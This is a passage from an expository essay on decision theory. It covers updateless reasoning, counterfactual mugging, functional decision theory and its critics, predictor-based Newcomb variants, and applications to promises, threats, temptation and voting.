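Gauthier could instead require that having the disposition makes your life go better now. This would spare the islander, but Parfit objects that it would also release people from many promises. Gauthier's farmer, for example, could stay at home instead of returning his neighbour's help.

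An updateless agent cannot adopt Gauthier's revised view, because asking how a policy has turned out is a way of updating. But a policy can be more specific than a simple disposition to ignore threats. Now that rescuers have landed, giving in would no longer lead to slavery. The islander could have planned to ignore threats until rescuers arrived and to give in after that. This plan might invite one last threat, but he would lose only a coconut by giving in to it.

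Parfit blocks this solution by assuming that any qualified disposition would have protected the islander less well. Gauthier himself had argued that any qualification might make such a disposition less valuable in advance. On Parfit's assumption, an updateless islander should also die over the coconut if lapses were unlikely enough.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The islander has at least benefited from his disposition to ignore threats, since it once saved his life. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent could have benefited only if a coin had landed the other way. A reliable and honest predictor named Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, so it asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

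Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it has had no chance to precommit, and it will never meet Omega again. MacDermott and colleagues describe updatelessness as acting on a commitment that you never made but wish you had made, and this is what paying Omega would be. McClennen's resolute chooser has no earlier plan to keep to. Gauthier's 1994 test would also let the agent keep the $100, since paying leaves it worse off than if it had never had such a commitment.

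Nesov makes the case harder by supposing that the coin was bound to land tails. Even on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there would then be almost no branch in which anyone received the $10,000. The only reason to pay is that the agent once did not know how the coin would land.

A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar version. A promoter is selling the last two $100 tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and one of them must win. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another commenter would repay him because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a friendship to protect and may want similar favours from him in future, and neither incentive exists in Omega's case.

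Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give a version in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that does not need a superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that it is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one-half and she loses 25 cents every time.

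If Alice ranks policies, she should therefore hide a low card, even though showing it would certainly save her 25 cents. If she and Bob played repeatedly, she would have an ordinary reason to hide it, because Bob would learn from her choices. In a single game, the policy of hiding a low card helps her only in the case where she draws a high one instead.

The cases differ greatly in what it costs to keep to the policy:

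| Case | Sure cost of keeping to the policy | Average advantage ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, 99% accuracy | $1,000 | $979,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | $4,950 |
| Mechanical blackmail, 0.09% error rate | $999,000 | $100 |
| Bomb, with death valued at $10 million | $9,999,900 | About $100 |

Keeping to the policy seems reasonable in the first two rows and mad in the last two. The updateless argument is the same in all four, because an updateless agent weights each certain loss by the prior probability of facing it. Someone who pays Omega but avoids the bomb therefore needs a reason from outside these calculations, such as valuing death differently or doubting the stated error rate.

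### Which prior binds the agent

The figures in the last column depend on what the agent believed beforehand. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines another predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Let p be the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

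Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega depends on how common it would have expected each kind of predictor to be before meeting one. An agent that ignores No-mega once Omega has appeared and asked for the money has updated on whom it met. If it may do that, it is hard to see why it may not also update on how the coin landed.

Uncertainty about a predictor's reliability has a similar effect. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its blackmailer never errs, but thinks there is a 1% chance that she is careless and wrongly expects payment from 5% of refusers. The average error rate is 0.05%, so refusing costs $500 on average, less than the $1,000 it would cost to pay. If a letter arrives, the agent knows that she is careless. Had it known this from the start, it would have planned to pay, because refusing a careless blackmailer costs $50,000 on average. It still refuses, because its policy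 already allowed for this possibility.

If the agent should have assigned a 10% probability to the blackmailer being careless, refusing would have cost $5,000 on average, and its policy was a mistake from the beginning. An updateless agent can learn from experience, but only in the ways its prior made worthwhile, so a badly chosen prior can trap it in a bad policy.

A little doubt about the predictor also greatly changes the calculation in Bomb. Suppose the agent originally gave a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor was a fraud who placed bombs by tossing a coin. Under a policy of taking Left, the chance of burning to death is then about one in two million, so the policy is worthwhile only if D is below about $200 million. If the chance of fraud was one in ten thousand, D must be below about $2 million. Many people may refuse to take the bomb partly because they find doubts like these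 hard to set aside, even when MacAskill stipulates the error rate. These doubts would not change the calculation for an agent that was confident in the stated rate.

A prior can also omit a possibility. *Embedded Agency* explains that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. An ideal Bayesian's prior includes all of them, but a real agent may meet something it has never thought of. It may also have fixed its policy too early, perhaps to commit before a rival did.

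### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a way for an updateless agent to respond when it discovers a possibility it had overlooked. A closed-minded agent keeps to its old plan, which may be disastrous and is sometimes impossible, as when it discovers a rule forbidding the move it had planned. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

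The post's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice sees what the other driver does before she acts. A normal opponent predicts her policy perfectly, and swerves if he expects her to drive on whatever he does. A crazy opponent always drives on. Suppose Alice gains 1 if only her opponent swerves, loses 1 if only she does, and loses 10 if they crash. Let p be the prior probability that he is crazy. Her policies for when he drives on are worth:

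- Drive on: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p
- Swerve: −1

Driving on is the better policy if p is below 2/11, or about 18%. Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers. She plans to drive on, expecting her opponent to swerve. When he does not, it occurs to her for the first time that he may be crazy. She crashes if she is closed-minded, but if she is open-minded, she works out what p should have been before the game and swerves only if it was above 18%.

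Revising her prior in this way differs from ordinary updating. Suppose she concludes that p should have been 10%. On that prior, driving on was worth −0.1 and swerving −1, so she drives on. A normal opponent would have foreseen this and swerved, so she knows that her opponent is crazy and that they will crash. If she updated on that knowledge, she would swerve and lose 1. Because she revises only her prior, she keeps to her commitment and is sure to lose 10.

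If she concludes that p should have been 50%, she drops her old commitment. A normal opponent can exploit this by driving on to make her think of crazy drivers, so that she swerves. The post shows that an agent whose awareness grows cannot always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also avoid such exploitation. It describes a version of open-mindedness that keeps to the old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but favors the version that accepts some exploitation in order to follow a better policy.

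The agent's action depends largely on how it decides what its prior should have been. Giving each kind of opponent an equal chance leads Alice to swerve, while studying how crazy drivers come about might lead her to drive on. Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between her old probabilities the same but does not specify a probability for the new possibility. The post leaves open how to set the prior and allows that agents may come to endorse different principles for doing so.

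This freedom could leave Alice with no real commitment. When she faces a crash, she has a strong motive to decide that she should have expected more crazy drivers. If she can choose her principles once she sees the crash coming, she can justify dropping any policy that is about to hurt her, and an opponent who knows this has no reason to swerve. To remain committed, she must revise her prior by a standard that does not depend on which prior would save her now.

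Open-mindedness also doesn't help an agent whose prior was complete. In counterfactual mugging, the agent always knew that the coin might land tails, and in Bomb it always knew that the predictor might err. When it sees the tails or the bomb, it learns which possibility is real but doesn't discover a new one, so an open-minded updateless agent still hands over the $100 and still takes the bomb.

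## Whether the theories give definite advice

MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note". Under FDT, an agent must work out what else would be different if its decision function gave another output, but nobody has a general method for doing this. For each puzzle, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graph of what depends on what, and their agent takes it as given. Critics can therefore suspect them of choosing the answer first and then drawing a graph that produces it.

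### One set of probabilities, two graphs

The suspicion is easiest to test on the smoking lesion, a version of the harmless-smoking case with numbers. The inborn condition is a lesion that causes fatal cancer 99% of the time, and people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

The smoking problem is Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, and cancer to an empty box B. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same table of probabilities for both problems, so an evidential agent again calculates an expected value of $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. A causal agent can also reuse its graph.

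Only the FDT agent needs a new graph. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow leads from the output of its decision function to the forecast. In the lesion problem, no such arrow leads to the cancer, and if one did, the agent would abstain from smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for leaving the arrow out. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators must agree because the sum has only one answer. Both might also be pink, but replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other. The forecast is supposed to depend on the decision as the two answers depend on the sum, while smoking and cancer are only statistically linked. The distinction is not arbitrary, but applying it to a new case requires a way to tell the two kinds of link apart.

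### Supposing that a function gave another answer

If a function outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent must therefore consider a counterpossible, a conditional whose antecedent could not have been true.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians often suppose something impossible in order to refute it. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. In such reasoning, whatever follows from the supposition would be true if the supposition were, and anything follows from a contradiction. So if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent that reasoned this way could not rank its options.

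The agent might try to ignore the unwanted consequences, but it would presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic. Schwarz objects that some of those certainties entail that the function does not give the supposed output. In probability theory, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so the agent would have to be certain both that the function gives this output and that it doesn't. Its revised beliefs would then not be probabilities. That would also undermine the appeal to Joyce's theorem, which assumes that an agent's beliefs stay coherent when it supposes an act.

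Schwarz also asks whether the agent's function, if it gave a different output in this problem, would still give its actual outputs in other problems. If not, FDT might recommend an act in this problem because of the benefits of acting differently in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They note that mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. But a mathematician does not yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas the FDT agent in their paper is almost certain that it will take one box and still has to work out what would happen if its function output two-boxing.

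They also argue that causal agents imagine impossibilities, because a causal agent pictures its act changing while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, arguing that a causal agent considering taking one box can imagine its decision function outputting one-boxing too, while the contents of the box stay the same.

### Why correlation is not enough

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog extends this objection. A predictor will rarely run exactly the agent's algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about whether the predictor's slightly different algorithm would have given a different output if the agent's had, so FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the simulation is exact.

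An obvious repair is to use correlations, so that the agent compares how much money it would expect to have on learning that its algorithm outputs one-boxing with how much it would expect on learning that it outputs two-boxing. This avoids supposing anything impossible, but it turns FDT into updateless EDT. If the predictor only checks for a gene that most two-boxers carry, learning that its algorithm outputs one-boxing would give the agent evidence that it lacks the gene, so under this version it should take one box. By the same reasoning, it should give up smoking in the lesion case, which is the advice FDT was meant to avoid.

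Counting only correlations with other algorithms does not solve the problem. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your output is now correlated with another algorithm's output, so under this restriction you should abstain, even though your decision affects the check no more than it affected the lesion.

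The argument shows that FDT needs something besides correlation, but it doesn't show that updateless EDT would be a bad theory to end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend abandoning it. The agent must choose without knowing its own desires, and if evidential agents all abstain, smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion among them. The gene case may have a similar defect, since the gene cannot be correlated with taking one box in a population where everyone does so.

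One of the cases they prefer is XOR blackmail, from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on getting the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. But let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The two policies have these expected costs:

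- Pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- Refuse: t × $1,000,000

Updateless EDT therefore recommends refusing, as FDT does. The case counts against ordinary EDT but gives no reason to prefer FDT to updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems whose definition philosophers already question.

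### Two calculators

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then negates the result. If a minus sign means "positive" abroad, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The physical processes are the same on either interpretation, so MacAskill concludes that they don't settle whether the algorithms are the same.

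Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how its symbols are interpreted. The agent should take one box if they are read so that the simulation runs the algorithm, and both boxes if they are read so that it doesn't. A more permissive account of computation might count too many things as running the algorithm. For example, if some part of the US economy happened to have the right structure, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes.

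The Alignment Forum post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) proposes a way to do without such facts. Two processes match if relabelling inputs and outputs can turn one into the other, as adding or dropping minus signs does for the calculators. The agent starts from the causal answer, looks for parts of the world that match its own decision-making, and acts on a match only if it expects to gain from it. Nobody has found a match with the US economy that an agent could use.

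Relabelling alone is too easy, however, because for a single choice between two acts, anything with two possible states will match, including a lesion that is either present or absent. The post excludes the gene on the ground that we would need to see it change with the agent's decision before counting it as a predictor, and recommends randomised trials to find out what a supposed predictor is tracking. These tests do more than the relabelling to separate predictors from genes. They also explain why the advice should change somewhere between a gene and a full simulation, which MacAskill had called an implausible jump, since the change comes where the forecast begins to respond to how the agent decides.

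The proposal still doesn't always give definite advice. If the agent expects to take one box, it thinks box B is 99% likely to be full. By causal reasoning, taking both boxes is then worth $991,000, which is more than the $990,000 it expects from acting on the match between prediction and choice, so it should take both. But once it expects to take both, doing so is worth only $11,000 by causal reasoning, and it should go back to one box. The rule needs to specify which expectation the agent should start from.

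### An agent that does not know its own function

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents never face the problem of counterpossibles. He accepts CDT, but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. His reply depends on what "my decision function" refers to. The number eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, since there might have been seven. Likewise, a particular function could not have given a different output, but an agent might have used a different function. Philosophers call a supposition about the particular function *de re*, and one about whichever function the agent uses *de dicto*. Yudkowsky and Soares intend the *de re* reading, which is impossible, whereas the *de dicto* reading is false but possible.

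Schwarz had similarly asked why an FDT agent shouldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act. According to Kocurek, the *de dicto* reading arguably still gives the advice FDT's defenders want. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had used a function that outputs two-boxing, a predictor with a reliable indicator of how that function behaves would have left box B empty. In the lesion case, the lesion was there from birth, so it would have been the same whichever function the agent used.

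The impossible supposition matters only to an agent who is certain which function it uses. Let f be the function the agent actually uses, and let F stand for whichever function it uses in a given possible world. Write P(X ‖ Y) for the probability of X on the counterfactual supposition that Y. Kocurek's condition, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness, is that for an option a

P(F = f ‖ F outputs a) = P(F = f ‖ f outputs a) = 1

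In words, the agent is sure it would still be using f even if its function had recommended something else. Few people understand how they decide well enough to be sure of this, so when they imagine deciding differently, they can allow that they would have been using a different function. But the condition might hold for someone after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or for an AI system that can read its own source code. FDT was designed with such systems in mind, so the reply leaves the problem unsolved for the agents the theory was mainly meant for.

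For those agents, Kocurek points to several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and compare them all by their similarity to ours. Others put mathematical facts into causal models. He and Ethan Jerzak favour treating an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what the agent's words mean.

This last account resolves the worry about probabilities. When an agent supposes that A and not-A are both true, its "not" no longer means what ours does within the supposition, so it can give "A and not-A" a probability of 1. We can still give that combination a probability of 0 in our own sense of "not". The agent's beliefs then obey the usual axioms, as long as we state the axioms in our language rather than the agent's. The supposition also doesn't imply everything, because the words can change meaning without making every sentence true.

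The agent still has to choose among many reinterpretations. Kocurek says that which ones are reasonable depends on context, and he admits that the problem remains in this sense. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which assumptions about dependence bring them the most utility in typical cases. That would produce definite advice, but the agents would be choosing their assumptions to fit the rewards, which is close to what the critics suspected FDT's defenders of doing.

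The *de dicto* reading also has trouble with the identical twin. If one twin had used a different function, the other would have used it too if the difference arose before the copying, but not if it arose afterwards. Two strangers who happen to use the same function have no common origin, so there is no reason to think that a change in one would bring a change in the other. FDT's claim that a decision settles the output wherever anyone computes the function seems to need the *de re* reading.

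### Putting the decision rule in the graph

Mechanised causal graphs make it easier to see where this difficulty arises. In these graphs, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. An act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects the money through the act and the forecast, so intervening on the rule changes both.

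The graphs also help show when a puzzle is well defined. If the forecast depended on the act, and the act depended on seeing the forecast, the arrows would form a loop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this loop by always making forecasts depend on the rule.

They also set out what an agent would need to know to use each theory. An agent using EDT could watch similar agents and record how they fare. An agent using updateless CDT could assign decision rules to agents at random and record the results. This experiment would distinguish cases with predictors from cases with lesions, without anyone having to decide whether two systems run the same algorithm. Assigning people a rule of abstaining would not change who has the lesion, but assigning them a rule of one-boxing before the predictor studies them would change her forecasts.

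FDT has no comparable experiment, because it requires a "logical" intervention that changes how the twins' code compiles everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an epistemic problem, because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find out what such interventions do. We can draw the arrow between the twins or leave it out, and we cannot learn from the graph which is right.

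### Which theories the charge hits

Choosing a policy ex ante is a separate step from deciding what would follow from a different policy, and only the latter can require counterpossibles:

| Theory | How the agent supposes a different policy | Smoking lesion | Identical twin | Counterpossibles needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | As evidence | Abstain | Cooperate | No |
| Updateless CDT | As a physical change in itself | Smoke | Defect | No |
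| FDT | As a change wherever the function is computed | Smoke | Cooperate | Yes, if it is certain which function it uses |

All three theories recommend leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes, so this advice does not depend on impossible suppositions. Only FDT recommends both smoking and cooperating with the twin, and it relies on logical dependence to do so. Someone willing to give up either recommendation can keep updatelessness and avoid most of the charge.

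Meacham's cohesive theory also avoids it, since it works with either causal or evidential supposition. Dai's UDT is harder to classify. MacDermott and colleagues say it is intended to be evidential, but it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the lesion. They suspect that Dai has the same notion of dependence in mind as Yudkowsky and Soares.

Even the evidential version can fail if an agent knows too much about itself. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski warns that EDT breaks down for programs that can prove what they will do. Such a program assigns its other options a probability of zero, so using the usual formula for conditional probability to evaluate them would mean dividing by zero.

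Updatelessness also reintroduces counterpossibles if the agent must ignore a mathematical fact. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega replaces the coin with the parity of some digit of pi. Omega can work out what the agent would have done if a real coin had landed the other way by simulating the agent and showing it that result. But a simulated agent that is told the wrong parity might calculate the digit and notice that Omega is lying. To prevent this, Omega would have to tamper with the part of the agent's reasoning that computes the digit. Martín Soto, in a draft quoted beneath the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, argues that there is no principled way to pick out that part.

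## Uses outside the predictor puzzles

CDT and EDT recommend different choices even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and people often predict one another's behavior at least that well. Policy reasoning might therefore matter for promises, threats, self-control and elections, even though nobody is likely to meet the 99% accurate predictor of the standard puzzle. People also have more ordinary reasons to keep to a policy in all of these cases.

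### How good the predictor has to be

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. With the usual prizes, the evidential values are:

- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The first is larger when 2R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, so R must exceed 0.5005. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the prizes. If box A held a tenth as much as a full box B, R would have to exceed 0.55.

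Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal suspects that many people would still take one. One-boxing would also be the better choice under EDT, since its expected payoff would be $600,000, compared with $401,000 for two-boxing.

A causal agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is. For an FDT agent, it matters how the predictor achieves her accuracy. Suppose she is right 60% of the time because she studies how the agent reasons, but does it badly. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that her errors weaken the dependence between prediction and decision without removing it, so the agent should take one box. Now suppose she is right 60% of the time because tall people tend to take one box and she measures everyone's height. Deciding differently would not change the agent's height, so the agent should take both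 boxes.

### Newcomb's problem with present-day means

In August 2026, Neal described a practical way to build a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor groups people by facts such as height, birthplace and whether they have taken a philosophy course. She needs to know how many people in each group take one box. Their answers to a hypothetical question would be unreliable, so she tells a sample of people that they face a real predictor with a certain record, and fakes evidence of that record. She adjusts the claimed record until it matches one she can achieve.

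Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If she predicts the more common choice in each group, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. She can be equally accurate about both by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger one. She is then right 77% of the time, far above the cutoff.

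The participants must not know enough to work out the forecast before they choose. In a story that Neal discusses, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that box B is empty. Participants who do not know which group they are in can still treat their own choice as 77% reliable evidence of the forecast.

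The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried something similar in 1992. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. There was no program, but a simple rule later applied to those earlier answers would have predicted the choices correctly about 70% of the time. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, because the rule was fitted to the same 40 people. Neal also notes that only about a dollar was at stake.

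Neal's case for taking both boxes begins with a simpler version, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. She fills box B for all the participants if most people take one box, and for none of them otherwise. The participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. Someone who considers himself typical should think that if he takes one box, box B is 80% likely to be full, so EDT recommends taking one box. But either everyone finds a million dollars in box B or nobody does, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers in both cases.

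With several groups, many things might link a person's choice to the forecast, such as genes, religion or a book that was popular in their town. Neal argues that anyone who knew the link would see that they should take both boxes, and that since this holds for every possible link, they should also take both when they don't know which it is. Ahmed had already answered an argument of this kind by saying that once people learn the link, their choice is no longer evidence about the box, so they face a different problem. Evidential theorists can answer Neal the same way, but they can no longer dismiss the case as science fiction.

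The argument is much weaker against FDT, which also recommends taking both boxes if the groups depend on height or birthplace. However, the predictor's figures come from other people's choices, and an FDT agent would count its decision as affecting the figures if enough of those people used the same decision function. This is unlikely in a sample of ordinary people.

Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail. In that case, he recommends taking only one box on causal grounds, because the person choosing might be the simulation.

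### Other reasons to keep to a policy

People who accept a cost for the sake of a policy usually have other reasons as well:

| Explanation | Why the person accepts the cost now | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Other people will hear about it | Nobody will find out |
| Repeated play | The same partner will respond next time | This is their last dealing |
| Habit | An exception would make later lapses more likely | One lapse would have no effect on later ones |
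| Changed preferences | The person wants to do it for its own sake | The person stops caring about it |
| Policy | Somebody conferred a benefit after forecasting this choice | Nobody could have forecast it |

CDT can accept all of these reasons except the last, so finding out whether people reason about policies requires cases in which only the last reason applies.

### Promises

In Gauthier's story, a farmer about to retire to Florida has no reputation to protect and will never need his neighbour's help again. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, changes the story to separate keeping a promise from following a policy. In this version, farmer A harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that farmer B has harvested the rest. They have never discussed it, and B helped only because he expected A to return the favour. Thoma thinks A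 can decline to do so without being instrumentally irrational, that is, without failing to serve his own ends.

An updateless theorist would disagree if B is a good judge of what A will do, because without a policy of returning favours, A would have had to harvest the other half himself. A norm of promise-keeping gives A no reason to help, because he promised nothing. The two explanations therefore make different predictions about people who receive help they did not ask for.

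An experiment could test for the policy reason. Strangers would be paired for a single, secret deal in which one could lend the other money. In half the pairs, the lender would question the borrower before deciding whether to lend. In the other half, a coin toss would decide. If borrowers trusted after questioning repaid more often than those chosen by coin toss, reputation and repeated play could not explain the difference. But those borrowers might repay out of gratitude for being judged honest. Honest people might also be better at passing the questioning, so the experimenters would need to measure everyone's honesty beforehand.

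### Threats and commitment races

Suppose a shopkeeper loses $100 to each theft, and prosecuting a thief costs her another $500. If she never prosecutes, she has forty thefts a year and loses $4,000. If thieves know that she always prosecutes, she has four thefts and loses $2,400. Prosecuting is the better policy, though each prosecution leaves her $500 poorer. CDT also supports prosecuting if news of each prosecution prevents more than five later thefts.

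On the day she closes the shop for good, this causal reason disappears. She still has a policy reason if the last thief could have foreseen that she would prosecute even then. Anger could also lead her to prosecute, and Schwarz thinks a vengeful streak of this kind can serve in place of FDT. We could distinguish the two motives by how she treats a thief who knew nothing about her and could not have guessed her policy. An angry shopkeeper would still prosecute him, but one who prosecutes only to deter would let him go if that didn't encourage others, because no policy would have deterred him.

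Threats become more dangerous when both sides can commit. Suppose two drivers play Chicken for the same stakes as Alice. A driver who swerves alone loses 1, each driver loses 10 in a crash, and neither wins or loses anything if both swerve. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins, because the other then does best to swerve. This leads to a commitment race, in which each driver wants to commit first, preferably without waiting to see what the other has done.

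Let c be the probability that the other driver has already bound himself to drive on. Suppose that a driver who remains free to choose will swerve. His two options are then worth:

- Bind himself: (1 − c) × 1 − c × 10 = 1 − 11c
- Stay free: −c

Binding himself is better if c is below 10%. If both drivers think c is below 10%, both throw away their steering wheels and each loses 10.

Ranking policies in advance does not prevent this. Each driver may have picked the policy that was best by his prior, and an updateless driver keeps to it even when he sees the other's steering wheel in the road. Two FDT drivers who know they share a decision function will avoid the crash, because each compares a loss of 10 if both bind themselves with no loss if both stay free. If the drivers reason differently, each needs to know how his policy affects the other's, and FDT has no general method for working that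 out.

### Temptation

Suppose a woman plans to go to the gym on ten evenings. Each visit causes her 3 units of discomfort that evening and brings her 5 units of health benefit later. On any evening, she gives everything after it half its usual weight. On the first evening, she therefore values that night's visit at 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and each of the nine later visits at (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

| Plan | Value as she sees it tonight |
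|---|---|
| Go every evening | −0.5 + 9 = 8.5 |
| Skip tonight and go on the other nine | 9 |
| Never go | 0 |

If she thinks she will decide the same way every evening, she should go, because 8.5 is better than 0. But she would most like to make an exception for tonight, and she will want the same tomorrow. Gauthier suggested that tempted people should follow the preferences they still have about similar future occasions. Thoma replies that a tempted person would prefer a way of deliberating that allows just one exception. Instrumental rationality does not require her to treat similar evenings alike.

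Thoma's own example is a coffee break. Before it starts, she would rather watch one episode of a television show than none, and would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she prefers to watch a second. If she foresees this, she watches nothing, although at every moment she would rather watch one episode than none. Resolving to stop after one would seem to solve the problem.

Gauthier defends such resolutions by arguing that they belong to the best way of deliberating. Thoma objects that "best" has no fixed meaning here. The farmer wants the same things before and after his neighbour helps him, but the viewer's preferences change. After one episode, she would prefer a way of deliberating that lets her watch another. McClennen treats resisting temptation as cooperation between her earlier and later selves. Thoma answers that if the later self is a separate agent, she never agreed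 to the resolution, and if she is the same agent, she has changed her mind.

Thoma would rather give up the assumption that a person's preferences at the time determine what is rational for her to do. If the woman's deeper desires still favour the gym, her evening preference misrepresents them, and going is rational because it gets her what she wants. If those desires have changed too, the arguments from policies and cooperation still fail. Thoma sees one special case where a policy could help. When someone's deeper desires permit either of two rankings, sticking to one can save her from an outcome that is worse by those desires, such as a break with no television at all.

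Updateless decision theory ranks policies by a single utility function, so it does not fill this gap. The theory implies that the woman should go to the gym if that function represents her morning preferences, but it does not explain why those preferences should count for more than her evening ones.

Habit gives her a causal reason to go. As she sees it tonight, going is worthwhile if it raises her expected number of later visits by more than half a visit. We could test for this by closing the gym for one evening. If missing a visit weakens her habit, she should go less often afterwards, even though she did not choose to miss it. If she was going because she saw each decision as a sign of the others, the closure should make no difference.

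### Voting

Neal considers a referendum that passes only if more than half of those eligible vote for it. Suppose ten people are eligible, each would gain $1,000,000 if it passes, and voting costs each of them $1,000. The measure needs six votes, so a selfish voter who follows causal decision theory should vote for it if there is more than a 0.1% chance that exactly five of the other nine will.

If she thinks each of the others is 50% likely to vote, that chance is about 25%, so she votes. If she thinks each is only 10% likely to vote, the chance is about 0.08%, so she stays home. Ten causal voters who all expect low turnout will stay home and get nothing. Ten FDT voters who know that they share a decision function will compare getting $999,000 each with getting nothing, and vote. Yudkowsky and Soares may have this kind of case in mind when they say that FDT agents "form successful voting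 coalitions".

Causal voters can also do well. If each votes with a probability of about 94%, the chance of casting the deciding vote is almost exactly 0.1%, so none has a reason to change, and the measure nearly always passes. In this example, policy reasoning helps the voters reach the better of two stable patterns, but habit or a sense of duty could do the same.

A single vote will almost never decide a large election. Neal compares a selfish voter's position to the version of Newcomb's problem in which one forecast covers everybody, and concludes that she should stay at home. Most voters are less selfish than that. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan pointed out that as an electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls, but the number of people who would benefit rises. Someone who cares about all of those people can therefore have a good causal reason to vote.

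Neal also describes a tolerant, conscientious voter who supports the liberal candidate, while most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks her decision to vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, so under EDT she should stay at home. The same would be true under FDT if the conservative's conscientious supporters shared her decision function. People who vote from duty or habit would not reason this way. To find out whether anyone does, we could tell some voters that their candidate's supporters all think alike, without changing how close they expect the result to be, and see whether more of them vote.

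### Programs that can be copied

People rarely know how closely someone else's reasoning matches their own, but EDT can recommend cooperation on slight evidence. Neal considers a one-off prisoner's dilemma with the same stakes as Newcomb's problem, between two people from the same population. Suppose one of them has watched others in this position and seen half of them cooperate. EDT still recommends that she cooperate unless she has watched at least about 1,000 people, because her own choice is evidence about what the other player will do. Yet when people in the population are paired at random, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors.

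The link between two programs can be much closer, because people can copy a program's code and run it. Neal notes that a predictor could predict a program's choice perfectly by running a duplicate on a faster computer, if the program's surroundings were also artificial. He leaves open whether a program in that position should choose the same way a human should.

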